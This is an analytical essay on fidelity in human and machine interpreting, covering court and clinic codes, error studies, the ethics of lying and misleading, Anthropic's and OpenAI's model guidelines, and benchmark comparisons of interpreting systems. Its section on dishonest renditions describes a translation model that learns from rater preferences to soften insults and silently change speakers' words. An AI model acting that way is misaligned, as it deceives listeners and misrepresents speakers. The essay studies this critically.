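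AUSIT rules out advocacy, guidance and advice, while NCIHC's *Supplements* permit advocacy as a last resort, after the interpreter has tried milder steps such as asking a participant who knows the relevant fact to share it. Suppose an interpreter wonders whether a patient should be taking two blood thinners. NCIHC advises asking the clinician whether this is safe and then interpreting the question for the patient. That may settle the matter without anyone having to argue on the patient's behalf. If a clinician is about to sedate a patient and the interpreter sees a danger that nobody else is likely to catch, the interpreter has to speak while the patient is still awake.

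Even this more active interpreter must not alter the speaker's message, and NCIHC allows cultural context only on that condition. In one of its cases, a surgeon was brusque to the point of rudeness. The interpreter conveyed his tone and eventually asked the patient whether to say anything to him. She declined because she wanted a skilled surgeon and did not mind his poor social skills. If the interpreter had quietly made him sound polite, she would not have had that choice.

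### Speaking as "the interpreter"

Interpreters say "I" to mean the person they are interpreting for, so in court they refer to themselves as "the interpreter". If an interpreter said "I need a break", the request would appear in the transcript as the witness's. Indiana therefore requires interpreters to say "the interpreter requests a break". The National Council on Interpreting in Health Care applies the same principle in clinics, where everyone must be able to tell when interpreters are speaking for themselves.

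The formula matters most for corrections. A Washington interpreter who misspeaks says "interpreter correction" before the right word. Without those words, the jury would think the witness had changed his story. Sometimes later testimony reveals an error, for example by showing that an ambiguous word meant "watch" and not "clock". The interpreter then tells the judge which earlier answer to change. In Indiana, an interpreter who notices an error after testimony ends asks for a private conference with the judge and the lawyers and corrects it on the record. If somebody else alleges an error, the judge decides whether it is serious enough to correct and, if so, hears evidence on the right translation.

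NCIHC asks interpreters in clinics to weigh the importance of an error against the disruption of correcting it. NAD-RID prefers corrections to be discreet. Discreet corrections interrupt the conversation less, but the listener can miss them and go on believing the wrong version.

Rules also limit how interpreters may step out of role. A witness who doesn't understand a lawyer's question may turn to the interpreter and ask, "Does he mean, was I at home?" Even if the answer is obvious, the Washington interpreter puts the witness's question into English and waits for the lawyer to answer. AUSIT similarly requires bilingual staff who interpret alongside another job to make clear when they are interpreting and not to switch roles without notice.

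### What happens in court

The linguist Susan Berk-Seligson spent seven months observing interpreters in American courthouses and recorded 114 hours of proceedings for *The Bilingual Courtroom*, first published in 1990. The interpreters regularly changed the style of testimony. They added or dropped polite forms of address and hedges such as "well" and "sort of", and made some answers longer.

Berk-Seligson then tested whether such changes affect how listeners judge a witness. More than 500 mock jurors listened to recordings of a witness testifying in Spanish through an interpreter. The interpreter used polite forms such as "sir" in one version and left them out of the other, but the content was otherwise the same. Listeners to the polite version rated the witness as more convincing, competent, intelligent and trustworthy. In a similar comparison, hedges in the English rendition made the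 witness seem less credible. These were ratings of short recordings, not verdicts, so we can't tell from them how often an interpreter's "sir" has changed the outcome of a trial. But they do provide a practical reason for the rule against "No, Your Honor".

Sandra Hale studied recordings of Spanish–English hearings in local courts in New South Wales. In a 1997 article on register, Hale found that interpreters tended to make witnesses' speech more formal in English and lawyers' speech less formal in Spanish. Adjusting speech to suit the listener is considerate in everyday life, but in court it breaches the duty of fidelity because it makes the witness sound more polished to the judge and the lawyer sound plainer to the witness. In the 2004 book *The Discourse of Court Interpreting*, Hale adds that interpreters often left out words such as "well" and "now" at the start of lawyers' questions,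 although lawyers use these words to challenge an answer or keep control of the exchange.

The wording of a question can change the testimony. The Washington manual cites a 1974 experiment by Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer, who asked people how fast two cars had been going in an accident. People gave higher speeds when the question used "smashed" than when it used milder verbs, and "smashed" also led some to remember broken glass that wasn't there. The experiment didn't involve interpreters, but an interpreter also has to choose a verb when translating a lawyer's question about a collision.

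### What happens in clinics

For a study published in 2003, Glenn Flores and colleagues recorded 13 visits by Spanish-speaking families to a paediatric clinic. Six visits had hospital interpreters. In the others, whoever was available interpreted, including nurses, social workers and, once, an 11-year-old sibling. The researchers counted 396 errors, about 31 per visit, and just over half were omissions. They judged that 63% of the errors could have had clinical consequences, with a lower share for the hospital interpreters (53%) than for the untrained ones (77%). One interpreter left out a question about drug allergies, and another told a mother to put an oral antibiotic into her child's ears.

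In 2012, Flores and colleagues published a larger study of 57 visits to two paediatric emergency departments in Massachusetts, again with Spanish-speaking families. They counted 1,884 errors and judged that 18% could have had clinical consequences.

| Who interpreted | Visits | Share of errors with possible clinical consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Professional interpreter | 20 | 12% |
| Untrained interpreter | 27 | 22% |
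| Nobody | 10 | 20% |

Among the professional interpreters, those with at least 100 hours of training made a median of 12 errors per visit, compared with 33 for those with less. Only 2% of the better-trained group's errors could have had clinical consequences, compared with 12% of the other group's. Years of experience made no significant difference.

Neither study assigned interpreters to families at random, and both counted possible rather than actual harm. The fall from 63% to 18% suggests that the figure depends heavily on the setting and on how researchers classify errors, so neither number is a general error rate for human interpreters. The comparisons within each study are more informative. Professionals did better in both studies, and trained ones did much better in the second. The comparisons also show that using an untrained interpreter, which is common and feels safe, may be no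 safer than managing without one.

The results complicate the claim that a machine is "as good as a human interpreter", because human interpreters differ so much. A system that matched the untrained group would be far worse than a professional with 100 hours of training, but it might be an improvement for a family that would otherwise have relied on the 11-year-old.

### What carries over to a machine

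Some human weaknesses don't apply to machines. Software isn't embarrassed to repeat an obscenity to a judge. It also doesn't get tired, whereas experienced conference interpreters in a 1998 pilot study made 11 errors of meaning in their first quarter-hour and 32 in their fourth. But a company can train its system to be polite, with the same effect on the listener as an embarrassed interpreter cleaning up the language. A model trained on human renditions could also reproduce human habits, such as the added "sir".

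The rules on small words transfer easily to AI. An earbud can leave "at seven" unchanged as easily as a human interpreter can, and a tester can check whether it does. The rules on unclear speech are harder to apply because they assume that the mediator can interrupt. An earbud that translates "the nurse gave me these" into Russian will usually choose a gender for the nurse without asking. Google's glasses have no loudspeaker, so they can't ask the other person to repeat anything. They could still alert the wearer when they miss a word, as a human interpreter would.

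Such a notice has to sound different from the translation. A system that imitates the speaker's voice would need to switch to another voice before saying "the translator did not catch the day", or the listener might think the speaker had said it. Court interpreters make the same distinction by referring to themselves in the third person. A separate voice is also useful for assistants that both translate and answer questions, since they change roles, which AUSIT forbids interpreters to do without notice.

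Court interpreters can relay a confusing question as it was asked because dealing with it is the job of the lawyers, who can object, and the judge, who can order a repeat. At a ticket counter there are only a traveller and a clerk, and they may not realise that they have misunderstood each other. An AI interpreter there still shouldn't guess at what the clerk meant, but it has more reason than a court interpreter to flag the confusion.

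Enforcement is the largest difference between human interpreters and AI. An Indiana court interpreter swears an oath before starting work. An interpreter who breaks Nevada's code can be removed from a court's list, and AUSIT investigates complaints against its members. These sanctions matter because listeners can rarely check an interpreter's accuracy as they listen. A translation earbud can't meaningfully take an oath and has no licence to lose, so any sanction has to fall on the company that makes it or the organisation that deploys it. AUSIT has issued a separate position statement on machine interpreting and AI.

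Human interpreters also have to turn down work that is beyond them. AUSIT treats interpreters who accept an assignment as implicitly declaring that they are competent in its language and subject. Timekettle makes a similar declaration when it advertises earbuds that support 54 languages. An error rate for each language would be the evidence for it.

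## When an unfaithful rendition is dishonest

A tenant whose landlord has kept her deposit tells him in Polish that she will sue, and an interpreter says in English, "I will sue you." Everyone in the room understands that the interpreter doesn't plan to sue. If the tenant had actually said that she might complain, the interpreter would have misinformed the landlord about what she said, but not about the interpreter's own plans. To see what the interpreter got wrong, and whether the error was dishonest, we need to separate several things that a speaker normally does at once.

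### Whose words they are

The sociologist Erving Goffman distinguished three roles in speaking in the essay *Footing* (1979). The animator makes the sounds. The author selects the sentiments and the words that express them. The principal is the person whose position the words establish and who is committed to it. Someone complaining to a neighbour about noise is usually all three. When a press secretary reads out a statement that a speechwriter drafted for the president, the press secretary is the animator, the speechwriter is the author, and the president is the principal.

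Interpreting splits the author's job. The tenant chooses the sentiment, and the interpreter chooses the English words and speaks them. With an earbud, the translation model selects the words and the synthesiser produces the speech. The tenant is the principal either way, and the landlord will hold her to what he hears. If the interpreter or the software changes the sentiment, she becomes answerable for a position she didn't choose.

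A faithful interpreter can therefore relay a bluff without lying. If the tenant doesn't intend to sue, any deceit is hers, because the interpreter vouches only that she said it. Court interpreters give this assurance explicitly when they take their oath. The maker of an earbud gives it implicitly by selling the device as a translator, since buyers expect a translator to convey what the other person actually said.

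American courts disagree about whether a rendition is the speaker's statement or the interpreter's. In *United States v. Nazemian* (1991), a federal appeals court treated an interpreter's words as the defendant's own. It told judges to consider who supplied the interpreter, the interpreter's skill and any motive to mislead, and whether people's later actions fitted the translation. In *United States v. Charles* (2013), another appeals court held that the English words of a telephone interpreter working for border officers were the interpreter's statements, so the defendant had a right to cross-examine the interpreter. On either view, someone has to be able to ask whether the rendition matches the source.

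### The argument from vouching

The case for calling some unfaithful renditions dishonest has four premises:

1. A mediator that delivers a rendition as the speaker's words vouches that it matches the source.
2. The listener relies on this and usually cannot check it.
3. If the mediator knowingly makes a silent change, the listener comes to believe that the speaker said something she did not say.
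4. Knowingly causing someone to hold a false belief is deception.

An AI that knowingly changes a speaker's words without telling the listener therefore deceives the listener. This holds even when the altered sentence is true, because the listener still forms a false belief about what the speaker said. A bleep doesn't deceive in this way, because the listener can hear that something is missing.

The argument needs only one part of the second premise, that the landlord relies on the interpreter. That reliance is strong here because the landlord is using a mediator precisely to understand a tenant he can't understand himself. A landlord who knows some Polish could catch the interpreter, but an interpreter who took that risk would still be trying to deceive him. Being unable to check makes the deception more likely to succeed and harder to correct.

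The change may also fail to produce a false belief. A landlord who sees the tenant slam the table will not believe she is patient, whatever he hears. In that case the mediator has tried to deceive him and failed.

### Lying, misleading and withholding

James Mahon's entry on lying and deception in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that they believe it. Some philosophers drop the intention to deceive. Thomas Carson's *Lying and Deception* (2010) instead requires that the liar warrant the statement, which means assuring the listener that it is true. Carson's definition suits interpreting well because the mediator gives the listener an assurance.

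Misleading someone means giving them a false belief without stating anything false. Jennifer Saul gives an example in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012). George wants to kill Frieda, who has a severe peanut allergy, and cooks her dinner in peanut oil. She asks whether he put any peanuts in the meal, and he truthfully answers that he didn't.

Withholding means not telling someone something. It often deceives nobody, as when a doctor declines to discuss another patient.

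The tenant said of the heater, "Fix it by Friday or I stop paying rent, I guess." An invented rendition might add "I've already talked to a lawyer." The mediator would be vouching that the tenant said this, which she didn't, though it wouldn't be claiming to have talked to a lawyer itself. If a rendition is short for "the tenant said this", the addition is a lie. Someone who thinks a lie must state the false claim in words would call the addition misleading instead, because the mediator never says "the tenant said". But if the landlord asks, "Did she really say that?" and an assistant that both translates and answers questions replies that she did, that reply is a lie even by the stricter definition.

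The softened rendition, "Could you fix it by Friday?", is misleading. Every detail in it comes from the tenant, but it gives the false impression that she is only asking.

Dropping "by Friday" from a first-person rendition misleads the landlord, who will take the rendition for the whole remark and conclude that the speaker set no deadline. The same omission would be mere withholding if a friend were passing on the gist. It would also be honest if the mediator said it was summarizing or had left something out.

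Saul argues that misleading someone is generally no better morally than lying to them, though many people think it is less bad because the listener draws part of the conclusion himself. George's case supports Saul, since his answer would have been no worse if it had been a lie. The listener's part in the conclusion is an even weaker excuse for a mediator. Frieda could have asked about the oil, but a landlord who hears a polite request has no reason to suspect that the original was an ultimatum. So a company can't defend a softened rendition by saying that each word in it is accurate.

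### Tidying, mistakes and good intentions

Few people want to hear every "um", and conference interpreters routinely smooth a speaker's delivery, so a mediator vouches for something less than a perfect match. How much less depends on the setting. A jury is entitled to hear the hesitations, but an audience at a trade conference probably isn't. One way to draw the line is to ask whether the listener would want to revise a belief or a decision on learning of the change. By this test, the lost Friday matters to the landlord, but a lost "um" would not.

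Makers could instead try to change what listeners expect. If every earbud softened complaints and everyone knew it, the landlord would hear "Could you fix it?" and know the tenant might be furious. Nobody would be deceiving him, but he could no longer tell an angry tenant from a patient one. Until the practice became common knowledge, it would deceive everyone who hadn't heard of it. A general disclaimer doesn't solve this, since a warning like Apple's that translations may be inaccurate prepares users for mistakes, not for deliberate softening.

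The argument covers only knowing changes, so it doesn't count honest errors as deceit. The system that translated a Chinese phrase as "It's called a podium" gave a false impression of what the speaker said, but the translation was a failed attempt at a match. Guesses are harder to classify. A system that didn't catch which day the speaker named and says "Friday" anyway doesn't know that "Friday" is wrong, so this isn't a lie in the traditional sense. The system is still at fault because it vouches for a match without grounds. This is closer to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, speech produced without concern for whether it is true.

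An unfaithful rendition can be dishonest whether or not software can know or intend anything, because the people who control the software can intend to deceive. A grocer who adjusts a scale to read heavy is cheating customers, even though the scale has no intentions. Similarly, a company that instructs its translation model to make complaints polite is deceiving the people who rely on the translation.

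The analogy fits less well when nobody chose the softening. Suppose a company trains a model on people's ratings of its translations, the raters prefer pleasant sentences, and the model learns to soften insults. This resembles a scale that has drifted out of calibration. At first the company is at most careless for not having tested the model. Once its own tests show the pattern and it keeps selling the product as a faithful translator, it is knowingly letting customers form false beliefs. The duty then includes testing for such patterns, because otherwise a company could avoid being dishonest by not testing.

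The most persuasive objection is that a change may be kind. A doctor tells a frightened woman, through an interpreter, that she has six months at best. The interpreter tells her that her illness is serious and that the doctors will do what they can. She sleeps better that week, but she also tells her sister abroad to wait until next summer to visit, because she doesn't know that she is likely to die before then.

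A deception meant kindly is still a deception, though the kindness might justify it. The justification is weak here because the interpreter could see her fear but knew nothing about the sister. Mediators usually can't judge well what a listener can do without, because they meet the people for a few minutes and don't see what happens next. Mediators also commonly soften words to keep the peace between two angry people, which is hard to justify for the same reason.

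OpenAI makes a similar argument in the October 2026 version of its Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave. In a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the company warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines that person's agency. For example, if a user might regret sending an angry email, the model may say so and help the user think it over, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision already made. A phone that removes a tenant's "damn" because she may well regret it by the evening has acted on such a prediction without asking her.

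Some alterations can still be justified, for instance to prevent immediate danger. The argument from vouching shows that they need a justification and that somebody has to answer for them.

### The wrong to the speaker

A silent change affects the speaker as well as the listener. The tenant has also lost something, and she would have lost it even if the landlord didn't care what she said.

When a mediator turns a tenant's ultimatum to her landlord into a request, her words lose the force she gave them. The philosopher Quill Kukla describes a comparable loss in a 2014 article on what Kukla calls discursive injustice. In Kukla's example, Celia manages a factory floor where nearly all the workers are men. She has the authority to give orders and uses the normal words for doing so, but the workers hear her orders as requests, which they feel free to ignore. Their prejudice changes the force of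 what Celia says. A mediator can also change the force of a tenant's words, even if her landlord would have taken her seriously.

She is also accountable for words she didn't choose. On Monday the landlord may sincerely say that she never gave him a deadline. She will remember giving one, and each will think the other is lying. If the rendition was in her own voice, or a good copy of it, a recording would support him.

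The psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson sued over quotations in a magazine profile by Janet Malcolm, including one in which he appeared to call himself an "intellectual gigolo". In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the US Supreme Court recognised that a made-up quotation can damage someone's reputation through the way it is phrased, or by making it seem that the person would say such a thing. The Court also accepted that journalists have to tidy what people say, and held that a deliberate alteration counts as a knowing falsehood in libel law only if it materially changes the meaning. A jury later found in Malcolm's favour.

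The Court's threshold is also reasonable for mediators, with two reservations. First, magazine readers know that a journalist has selected the quotations, whereas the landlord thinks he is getting everything the tenant said. Second, libel law protects reputation, so it doesn't help a speaker whom the alteration flatters. Softening the tenant's words made her seem nicer than she was, but it also removed her ultimatum, and she might prefer the landlord to be slightly afraid of her.

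The two wrongs can occur separately. If the mediator tells the landlord that it has toned down the tenant's words, the landlord isn't deceived, but the tenant may still object that it didn't deliver her message. If the tenant and her interpreter agree to tell the landlord about a lawyer who doesn't exist, only the landlord has grounds for complaint.

Consent works differently for the tenant and the landlord. If the tenant asked for the polite version, the landlord is right to take it as what she chose to tell him. This doesn't hold in court, where the judge wants to know how the witness actually spoke. If the landlord asks for politeness, he knows he is getting a softened version, but the tenant hasn't agreed to have her words changed.

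### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Two leading AI developers have published documents on how their models should behave, and both are relevant to interpreting. Anthropic's, *Claude's Constitution* by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), mentions translators. It uses "principals", in a different sense from Goffman's, for those on whose behalf the model Claude acts and whose instructions it should give weight to. When Claude translates for someone, that person is a principal and the other party to the conversation is not. Claude should still care about the other party's wellbeing. In a negotiation, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests.

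Claude must therefore be honest with the landlord whether he is using it to understand the tenant, which makes him the principal, or the tenant is using it to speak to him, which makes him the other party. Anthropic also rules out white lies and false impressions created by technically true statements or selective framing, so a softened rendition that misleads the landlord is dishonest even if it isn't an outright lie.

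Anthropic's honesty norms exempt "performative assertions", in which Claude voices claims that are not its own. Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, gives playing devil's advocate or another character as examples. When Claude translates a tenant's "I will sue you", the threat is also performative, since nobody takes it for Claude's own. But Claude is sincerely implying that the tenant said this, and the listener takes it that way. The exemption therefore makes sense for an interpreter only if it covers the translated words and not the implied claim that the tenant said them.

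The constitution is less clear about a property company that builds a translation service on Claude. Anthropic calls such a company an operator, and Askell and colleagues want Claude to follow an operator's unusual instructions when there is plausibly a legitimate business reason. An instruction to make tenants' complaints polite might have such a reason, since calmer calls are good for business, but following it secretly would differ from the constitution's own example. In that example, an airline tells Claude not to discuss the weather, and Claude tells a customer who asks that it can't discuss it. The customer knows Claude is holding something back, while a landlord who hears a softened complaint doesn't. By analogy, Claude could follow an instruction to leave out swearing if it told the listener, but should refuse to do it secretly. This is an inference, since the constitution doesn't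 apply the example to translation.

They do treat instructions from anyone other than a principal as information, which Claude needn't obey. If the tenant says "forget what I said about the rent" while Claude is translating for the landlord, Claude should translate that sentence and leave the earlier one unchanged. If the landlord says "forget that", he could be addressing either the tenant or Claude. The best guidance available for that case is the general advice to ask when something is truly ambiguous.

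OpenAI has written more directly about translation, though mainly with harmful content in mind. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to translate, summarise or otherwise transform text the user supplies, even when they would not be allowed to write it themselves. If a user asks how to say "is weed legal here? where can i get it?" in German, the model should translate it, and refusing counts as a violation. The model should "only output material drawn from the user's own input", and it may not fill in missing parts of forbidden content or correct dangerous instructions.

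Under this rule, coarse or unpleasant speech is not by itself a reason for an interpreter to refuse. The rule also discourages invention, but only because additions might do harm. It does not address a rendition that leaves out Friday or turns a demand into a request, since everything in that rendition comes from the input. The reasoning behind the rule also fits live speech imperfectly. OpenAI argues that transforming text adds little risk because the user already has it, but a landlord listening to Polish hears the tenant's words without understanding them. OpenAI's other reason, that many simpler tools can translate, fits his case better.

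The Spec's honesty rules are more relevant to the interpreter's problem. A February 2025 version called it "lying by omission" to deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. By that standard, knowingly dropping the deadline would be a lie to the landlord if he is the user, but the wording doesn't cover him if the tenant is the user.

OpenAI reorganised the Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, including honesty and "faithfulness to human intent" (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The model owes this faithfulness to the people who direct it, which can conflict with fidelity to a speaker's words when a user would like to hear something milder than what the speaker said. Honesty is more useful here. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises it as being truthful about what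 the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A translator that met this standard would tell the user if it had softened a remark or missed the day.

Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions, found them similar in philosophy and practice, and complained that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The older example about cannabis has the same weakness, because a reader wouldn't learn from it whether to keep a speaker's "I guess".

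Both companies offer only general principles about the wrong an unfaithful rendition does to the speaker. Anthropic wants Claude to weigh the interests of people it isn't working for, which should include an interest in not being misquoted, though Anthropic doesn't say so explicitly. The companies' documents also cover only some products. Askell and colleagues wrote for Anthropic's general-access models and acknowledge that some specialised ones don't fully fit, and a dedicated interpreting model could be one of those. Apple and Google build their own translation systems, so neither document applies to AirPods or Google's glasses.

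## Leaving things out and getting things wrong under time pressure

A conference interpreter listens to one sentence while still speaking the last one. If the speaker doesn't pause, the interpreter must soon either fall behind or leave something out. Live machine translation involves a similar tradeoff, though for different reasons. Most of the resulting errors are honest mistakes, but they can do as much harm as deceit to a listener who cannot check them.

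### Waiting or guessing

At 140 words a minute, the pace of a fairly slow formal speech, a two-second delay gives an interpreter about five words to work with, and a ten-second delay gives about 23. The extra words may include the verb, a "not", or the noun that clarifies an ambiguous word. But the interpreter has to remember them while speaking, and the audience hears the interpretation ten seconds late.

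Software can easily store a whole speech, so the main drawback of waiting is the delay itself, which developers can partly control. He and colleagues trained a single model to process audio in steps of one to twelve seconds, so it can run fast or carefully. An interpreter who loses a clause because the speaker is talking too fast has a good excuse, and a better one than a company whose system loses a clause because the company chose a short delay to improve its demonstration.

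### Omission, loss, distortion and invention

Suppose a health official says, "We'll open clinics in Leeds, Hull and York next spring, but only if the council approves."

Suppose a speaker says, "We'll open clinics in Leeds, Hull and York next spring if the council approves." An interpreter who is falling behind might say "three clinics" instead of naming the towns. This is a strategic omission, which drops a low-priority detail to save the main message. Uncontrolled loss happens when, for example, an interpreter who is still finishing the previous sentence misses the final clause, and the audience doesn't hear that the plan depends on the council's approval.

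A distortion misstates the source, as in "now that the council has approved". Invented content, such as a promise to hire two hundred nurses, has no basis in the source.

Listeners usually can't tell a strategic omission, in which somebody judged what mattered, from an uncontrolled loss, since both produce a smooth, slightly shorter sentence.

An interpreter who strategically omits something knowingly changes the message without telling listeners. At a conference this rarely deceives anyone, because few listeners would change their plans if they heard the omitted details, such as the names of towns. In courts and clinics the speaker can often pause for the interpreter, so there is less need to omit things.

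### Five systems and 26 interpreters

In *Machine interpreting competitiveness*, Ding (2026) compared five commercial systems with 26 people interpreting from English into Chinese. Fourteen were professionals with 3 to 20 years of experience, and twelve were advanced students. The systems were Tencent Meeting, Microsoft Teams, Youdao, iFlyrec and Doubao, which Ding labels A to E in random order because the aim wasn't to rank products.

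All the interpreters worked from the same two recordings, a prepared speech about AI that Rishi Sunak gave as British prime minister in October 2023 and an unscripted interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, from January 2026. Ding took two consecutive parts from each, for four texts in total. The interpreters learned the topic only when they arrived. They had a live English transcript on screen for half of their renditions, and the main results held with and without it.

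Two experienced interpreters, one of them Ding, divided each text into about 25 segments with one key message each. They then judged how each error would affect a listener. A major error distorts, contradicts or omits the key message, or adds something that changes it. A minor error costs some precision but leaves the key message intact. The score is

score = major errors + (minor errors ÷ 5),

so lower is better. In the second part of the speech, System B made five major errors, four of meaning or logic and one omission. It also made ten minor errors, nine of them small shifts in meaning. Its score was therefore 5 + 10/5 = 7.0.

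The table gives the number of human interpreters, out of 26, that each system outperformed.

| System | Speech, part 1 | Speech, part 2 | Interview, part 1 | Interview, part 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 22 | 21 | 3 | 6 |
| E | 19 | 16 | 2 | 10 |
| C | 18 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| A and D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

System B scored 7.0 on both parts of the speech, but 14.4 and 17.4 on the interview, where the professionals averaged 7.9 and 9.1. A conference organiser who tried System B on the opening address would badly misjudge how it would perform on the questions afterwards.

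The ratio of five minor errors to one major error came from an informal poll of ten working interpreters, and some results depend on it. If only major errors count, System B beats 15 people on the second part of the speech instead of 21, because some of its lead there came from the interpreters' many minor errors, most of which were omissions. Its results on the interview don't change.

### Similar scores, different mistakes

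Ding also looked at renditions with similar scores and counted the types of error in them. The figures for groups are averages.

| | Speech, part 2: System B | Speech, part 2: eight best interpreters | Interview, part 1: three best systems | Interview, part 1: four interpreters with the nearest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 7.0 | 6.0 | 15.0 | 14.6 |
| Major errors of meaning or logic | 4 | 1.2 | 11.0 | 5.8 |
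| Major omissions | 1 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 5.5 |
| Minor shifts in meaning | 9 | 2.4 | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| Minor omissions, except from lists | 0 | 5.9 | 0.7 | 10.5 |

Human interpreters mostly erred by leaving things out, while the machine systems mostly erred by changing what was said. When Sunak said AI would bring growth, jobs and change for the better, interpreters often dropped one or more of the three, but the best systems generally kept them all.

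Not all of the human omissions were strategic. In the second part of the speech, counting items from lists this time, the eight best interpreters averaged 1.5 major omissions and 10.4 minor ones. The eight weakest averaged 9.0 and 19.3. The best interpreters dropped details and kept the main points, but the weakest lost many of both. Strategic omission is a skill that good interpreters have, but not all human interpreters do.

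It is hard to imagine a person producing some of the machines' distortions. Amodei said that models were becoming more capable every few months and that this "march has just been constant". Four of the five systems translated "march" as the month, which none of the interpreters did. Elsewhere, one speaker said "thank you for having me" and the other replied "Not at all." System B merged the two turns into a Chinese sentence thanking the host for not making the guest attend in person. System E mistook "engineering leads" (senior engineers) for "engineering leaks" and translated it as a leak of information inside Anthropic.

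A longer delay would have helped with only some of these errors. The rest of the sentence showed that the "leads" were people who no longer write code, so a system that waited for it could have ruled out "leak". The helpful context for "march" came before the word. Fixing the merged turns required telling two voices apart, and none of the five systems distinguished the speakers in its output.

Better speech recognition would not prevent every error. Ding traced four of System B's five major errors in the second part of the speech to words or sentence breaks that its speech recogniser got wrong. In the first part of the interview, only two of the eleven major errors had such a cause. The displayed English transcript showed no sign of having caused the other nine.

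Ding scored the quality of the Chinese separately, and the professionals scored higher than the systems on all four texts. The systems were marked down partly for carrying over the speaker's repetitions and fillers, such as "you know, I think, I think". That is fair at a conference, but in court a system that removed a witness's hesitations would be less faithful than one that kept them.

The study compares one speech with one interview, so other differences between them, such as speaking rate (about 170 words a minute for Amodei and 140 for Sunak), may explain part of the gap. It covers one language pair in one direction. Both men are native speakers with standard accents on clean recordings, which suits machines. The raters worked from anonymous transcripts but could probably recognise some machine output, especially in the interview, and harsher marking there would have widened the gap.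 They scored only the final on-screen text, so the scores don't reflect delay or any wording the system displayed and then replaced. The systems date from February 2026, so the exact ranks may already be out of date.

A 2026 study by Ioannidis, described by Ding, gives some support to the contrast between omission and distortion. In institutional speeches in English and Greek, a human interpreter made 49 errors, mostly omissions, and an AI system made 28. The rates of major errors were closer, at 1.9 per thousand words for the interpreter and 1.4 for the AI. The interpreter's major errors mainly lost information, while the AI's mostly changed references to institutions or the speaker's stance. The comparison favours the AI, because Ioannidis used text translation as a stand-in for machine interpreting. The system worked from a written transcript, so it couldn't mishear a word or run out of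 time.

Korybski and colleagues, also in 2026, tested real interpreting systems on Polish and English. By Ding's account, professionals did better than final-year students, who did better than the machines. When a speaker corrected himself in mid-sentence, accredited interpreters edited as they went, but the systems produced incoherent or drastically shortened output. So machines lose content too, and there is little reason to think the omissions are deliberate. The Polish study didn't weight its error counts by severity, so it is hard to say how many of the errors would have misled anyone.

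### Sentences that nobody said

In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues reported that Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, made up whole phrases or sentences in about 1% of the recordings they tested. Nearly 40% of these inventions were harmful, for instance because they added violence to an innocent story. They were more common where the speaker left long pauses, as people with aphasia (a language disorder that often follows a stroke) tend to do. In a cascade, the translation model would translate an invented sentence just as it would a real one.

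Those were versions of Whisper from 2023. The newer systems in Ding's study also produced false statements, but the errors Ding describes generally started from something in the source, such as a misheard word or a misplaced sentence break. The study counts major additions separately, and the published figures imply that the three best systems made none in the first part of the interview. This is encouraging, but it doesn't test for the problem found in Whisper, because Sunak and Amodei are fluent speakers. The speech of a patient searching for words after a stroke would be a much better test.

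Invention and distortion are also hard to separate. The "engineering leak" began as one misheard word, but the listener heard about a security incident that nobody had mentioned.

### Evidence from clinics

In a clinic, people usually take turns, so there is less pressure to translate while someone is still talking. But doctors say "um", change what they are saying partway through and soften their statements, much as people do in interviews.

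In *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026) took 14 passages of doctors' speech, averaging 78.5 words and including fillers, from recorded outpatient visits. A researcher read each passage aloud into the Google Translate app for six languages, while trained medical interpreters worked from the original recordings. Professional translators then translated all the results back into English. A clinician decided which errors mattered medically, without knowing the language or whether the app or a person had interpreted.

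The app made a clinically significant error in 28 of 84 renditions (33.3%), and the interpreters did so in 4 of 84 (4.8%). The app's error rate was 14.3% for Spanish and Vietnamese and 42.9% for Amharic, Arabic, Burmese and Swahili. In one passage, "sciatica" became "cyst".

The passages were several sentences long, so errors in a third of them do not mean that a third of the sentences were wrong. Translating everything back into English may also have added or hidden errors. However, the app was tested on a researcher reading the words aloud, which was probably clearer than the original doctors' speech. The interpreters had completed recognised training courses but did not hold national certification, so the gap does not come from comparing the app with unusually qualified interpreters.

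*Evaluating LingualAI* (Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. The researchers compared certified interpreters with LingualAI, an app that their own university in Houston developed, on scripted English and Spanish conversations in an ear, nose and throat clinic. Nine bilingual clinicians rated the recordings from 1 to 5. The researchers decided in advance that the app would count as no worse than the interpreters if they could rule out a gap of 0.3 points or more. It passed on terminology, meaning and completeness. It failed on clarity, grammar, cultural appropriateness and everything to do with the voice, and trailed by 1.13 points on fluency. When a doctor reassured a patient that some swelling was normal, the app kept the content but spoke in a stiff, mechanical rhythm that may not have sounded reassuring.

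The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Scripts are tidier than real speech, and Spanish is among the languages that machines handle best. The studies also measured different things, and average ratings are a poor way to find rare, dangerous errors. The Houston scripts had 33 lines. If 32 earned a 5 and one earned a 1 for naming the wrong drug, the average would be 4.88, higher than the 4.82 that the certified interpreters received for meaning.

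Results also vary with the language and the tool. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation*, a June 2026 study of outpatient consultations, calls its results promising but advises against replacing interpreters. It cites earlier work in which ChatGPT did better than Google Translate in Spanish but worse in Vietnamese.

There is less evidence for emergency departments. The Houston and Google Translate studies both tested spoken translation, and two emergency departments in Northern Ireland began a pilot in 2024 of handheld translators that can handle up to 108 languages, according to the Southern Trust's *Pocket translation device improving patient care* (2024). *Prevalence of Professional Interpreter Use in Emergency Departments*, a review from October 2026, is therefore too sweeping when it states that nobody had yet used AI tools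 for patient care or tested them on live speech.

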